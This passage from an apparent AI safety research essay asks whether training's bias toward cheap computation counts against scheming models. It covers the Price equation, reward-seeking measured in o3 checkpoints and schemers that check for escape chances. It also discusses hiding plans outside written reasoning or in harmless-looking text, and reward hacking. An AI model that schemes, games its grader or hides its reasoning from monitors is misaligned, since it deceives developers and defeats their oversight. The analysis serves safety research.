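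Δp = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/r̄.

If scheming lowers the score by 1%, the odds of scheming halve in about 69 rounds. If it lowers the score by 0.1%, they halve in about 690. A loss as small as the one in Carlsmith's estimate could therefore matter in a long training run, if the lost computation lowers the score and random variation isn't large enough to hide the difference. If the task leaves computation to spare, r₁ equals r₀ and the odds don't change.

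Nothing changes at p = 1 either, because a model that schemes in every attempt produces no honest attempts for training to reinforce. Under these simple assumptions, a small disadvantage can eliminate occasional scheming but not scheming in every attempt, so it matters whether the model comes to scheme every time before the disadvantage has had time to work. Real training can still alter a model that always schemes by changing its weights in other ways.

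The formula is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an artificial system chose from a fixed list of actions, and its reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but wasn't itself rewarded. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicts. If none of the actions had the trait, it could not spread.

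Training can reinforce even a trait that uses extra computation, if the trait tends to occur in attempts that score well for other reasons. For example, if a model thinks about its long-term aims mostly when it is also thinking carefully about the task, training might reinforce both.

The factor p in the formula also means that a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first, even if it scores higher. With a 10% higher score, a behaviour takes about 23 rounds to grow from 10% of attempts to half of them, but about 72 rounds if it starts at 0.1%. The model's state at the start of reinforcement learning therefore affects what it learns first. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this dependence, including "rich-get-richer dynamics". A trait that appears late may have started out rare, so its lateness is not evidence that it takes a lot of computation.

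### Reward-seeking grew late in one model's training

Researchers have not watched scheming develop in this way, but they have tracked a related trait, reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

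Their method gives two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tune one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers some behaviour and the developers prefer its opposite. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R(grader for, developers against) − logit R(grader against, developers for),

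where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that its developers like the same thing, and so may be trying to please the developers.

In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The last column converts the two percentages into the measure above.

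| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

On average across 14 other coding tests, o3 also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other.

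This evidence about learning order suggests that what guides a model's behaviour can keep changing far into training. It doesn't show that scheming appears late. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as future influence, and their test doesn't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes wanting reward in the current episode as one of several related motives whose boundaries blur in practice.

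The results do bear on part of the speed argument. A schemer and a model that simply wants a high score both have to work out what the grader rewards. In o3, the time this takes evidently didn't stop the habit from growing. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that suppressing the representation of the grader inside its model Claude Fable 5 lowered the reward the model earned in training. Thinking about the grader can apparently earn enough reward to make up for the time it takes. But a schemer also has to think about what a high score is good for and when to stop pretending, which doesn't obviously help with the task at hand. If running time counts against schemers, it is probably because of this additional reasoning.

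In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and sought reward more than before, but neither became severely misaligned.

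Differences in the range of training tasks might explain some of this. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make up for a very low starting probability. One plausible reason is that a habit may work on only one kind of task, whereas asking what the grader wants works on many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A method like this might show whether running time makes reasoning about long-term aims less common.

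### What depth would have to show

Computational depth is a more promising candidate than learning order because it describes the finished model. It is closest to the version of the speed prior that penalizes circuit depth. Three results from earlier sections suggest that training already disfavours long chains of computation. Image classifiers often leave spare layers unused, most of the learning in residual networks goes through short paths, and deep networks tend towards low rank, which may limit what a long chain of layers can express. A schemer needs a longer chain than an honest model because it has to reason from its aim to the value of playing along, and then to the task.

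An advantage of this reading is that speed is the number of layers a model uses to reach its answer, so it doesn't matter that every forward pass involves the same number of operations. If the bias exists, developers could also study its causes and try to strengthen it.

However, only the first of the three results concerns the depth at which a network reaches its answers, and it comes from small image classifiers. It does at least compare networks, which the speed argument requires.

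Even if language models share the bias, it is unclear what a model gains by leaving layers unused. Those layers run anyway, and the usual loss doesn't reward a network for ignoring them. The classifiers may have left their extra layers unused only because the earlier layers had already completed the task. In that case, a schemer could use the extra layers without penalty.

The comparison below assumes a model with 16 layers and a task that takes five. It shows what an honest model and four kinds of schemer might do on an ordinary training example, where the schemer decides to behave well.

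| Model | Use of its layers | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | Task in layers 1–5 | 5 |
| **Schemer that decides first** | Decision to play along in layers 1–3, task in 4–8 | 8 |
| **Schemer that checks afterwards** | Task in layers 1–5, check for a chance to escape in 6–12 | 5 |
| **Schemer that checks in parallel** | Task and check in layers 1–5, using different units | 5 |
| **Schemer with a stored decision** | Task in layers 1–5, with the decision built into the weights | 5 |

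Only the schemer that decides first has a greater depth than the honest model. A bias towards settling answers early would penalize it, but gradient descent could respond by rearranging the reasoning instead of removing it. The schemer that checks afterwards has a depth of 5 because the check doesn't change its answer. On an input where the check succeeded, the answer would change at around layer 12, but a schemer that waits for a real opportunity may never get such an input in training.

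A schemer that runs a check in parallel or stores a decision uses extra width or weights instead of extra depth, so a bias towards low depth would not count against it, though a bias towards simplicity might.

Depth would matter more if the task needed all 16 layers, or if the check were too long for the layers that remain. Developers could encourage the second condition by following Carlsmith's suggestion to make real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps, so that a careful schemer needs more reasoning. But the pressure against scheming would then come from the model running out of layers, and would exist even if training had no preference for shallow solutions. Hubinger's talk likewise describes speed in machine learning as traditionally more of a hard cap, set by the size of the model, than a soft bias.

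### Reasoning in writing

The 16-layer model answers after one forward pass. Current language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the number of layers then measures only a small part of their computation.

In a transformer, each layer can use the results of lower layers at the same position in the text and at earlier positions. However long the text is, a chain of computation therefore moves up at least one layer at every step and ends at the top layer. A model with 80 layers that reads a 1,000-page book can combine an enormous number of intermediate results, but it can't put more than 80 layers in sequence. Writing removes this limit. When the model produces a token, that token becomes an input to the first layer in the next forward pass, and the chain can start again from the bottom. After n written tokens, a model with L layers can have used a chain of up to

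L × (n + 1)

layers. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 80,080.

Prediction depth captures almost none of this. Suppose a model works through a long calculation in writing, ends with "so the total is 42", and then gives its answer. A readout might find "42" in an early layer of the last forward pass, since the model only has to copy it. The prediction depth would be low even though the chain that produced the answer ran through tens of thousands of layers. This probably matters in practice, since Csordás and colleagues mostly found no sign that Llama models use deeper chains within a forward pass for harder problems.

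A schemer that writes out its plans can reason at length, but 20 extra tokens for every 1,000 mean 2% more forward passes, and a person might read the plans. If it keeps its plans out of the text, every chain of reasoning has to fit into 80 layers. It can reuse a conclusion from an earlier position without repeating the work, but if that conclusion formed at layer 30, later reasoning can build on it only from layer 31 upwards. A hidden plan can therefore draw on a lot of information but can't involve many steps in a row, unless the model hides intermediate results in harmless-looking text.

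Evidence suggests that models do some of their reasoning about graders without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of these actions may have been habits that needed no reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one.

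Being aware of a grader and deciding to do well in training probably each take few steps, so these results don't show whether a model could also judge, without writing out its reasoning, whether an opportunity to escape is real. If that judgment takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, the limit on hidden reasoning is an obstacle to scheming. But that obstacle comes from the transformer's design, so a finding that networks classify easy images in early layers wouldn't affect it.

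### Cheap computation also favours shortcuts

If all these gaps were closed and training did favour whichever model computes least, this would count against schemers, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to models with the intended aims. In the patched digits, looking for the patch takes less computation than recognising the digit, so a speed bias would push towards a model that relies on the patch.

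Hubinger's ranking of models by speed avoids this problem by assuming training so varied that it rules out shortcuts. The three models it compares all score perfectly after such training. The honest model is the fastest of them because it already has the right aim and acts on it. A model with a pointer has to look up what its developers want, and a schemer also has to work out why it should play along. But if the coin is always at the right edge of the screen, a model that heads right without looking for the coin may be faster than all three.

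The same problem arises with reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example of reward-hacking, an AI-controlled boat spins in circles and collects reward, although it has no concept of reward. A penalty on reasoning would not affect this behaviour, because it involves no reasoning about the grader. Meinke also describes a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. If a penalty made that model stop thinking about graders, it might solve the task honestly, or it might cheat.

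Even if a speed bias removed a schemer, the model that replaced it might not be honest. In the case Carlsmith describes, training gradually turns the schemer into a model that wants a high score on the current task. Such a model has no plan to gain power later, but it may still deceive its developers whenever deception scores well.

The table compares learning order and depth with each premise of the speed argument.

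| Premise | Learning order | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|
| **A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip** | Does not measure reasoning: a model can learn a long or a short chain of it early or late | Measures it only if it delays the answer within a forward pass, so it misses parallel checks, later checks and most written reasoning |
| **This extra reasoning counts against the schemer in training** | A late start may only mean that a behaviour was rare at first; reward-seeking grew in o3 despite the reasoning it takes | Small image classifiers leave spare layers unused, but there is no known penalty for using them |
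| **The disadvantage outweighs the schemer's advantages** | Matters only if early aims last, and then either side may benefit, depending on which aims form first | No known rate of exchange between layers saved and the simpler aim a schemer can have |
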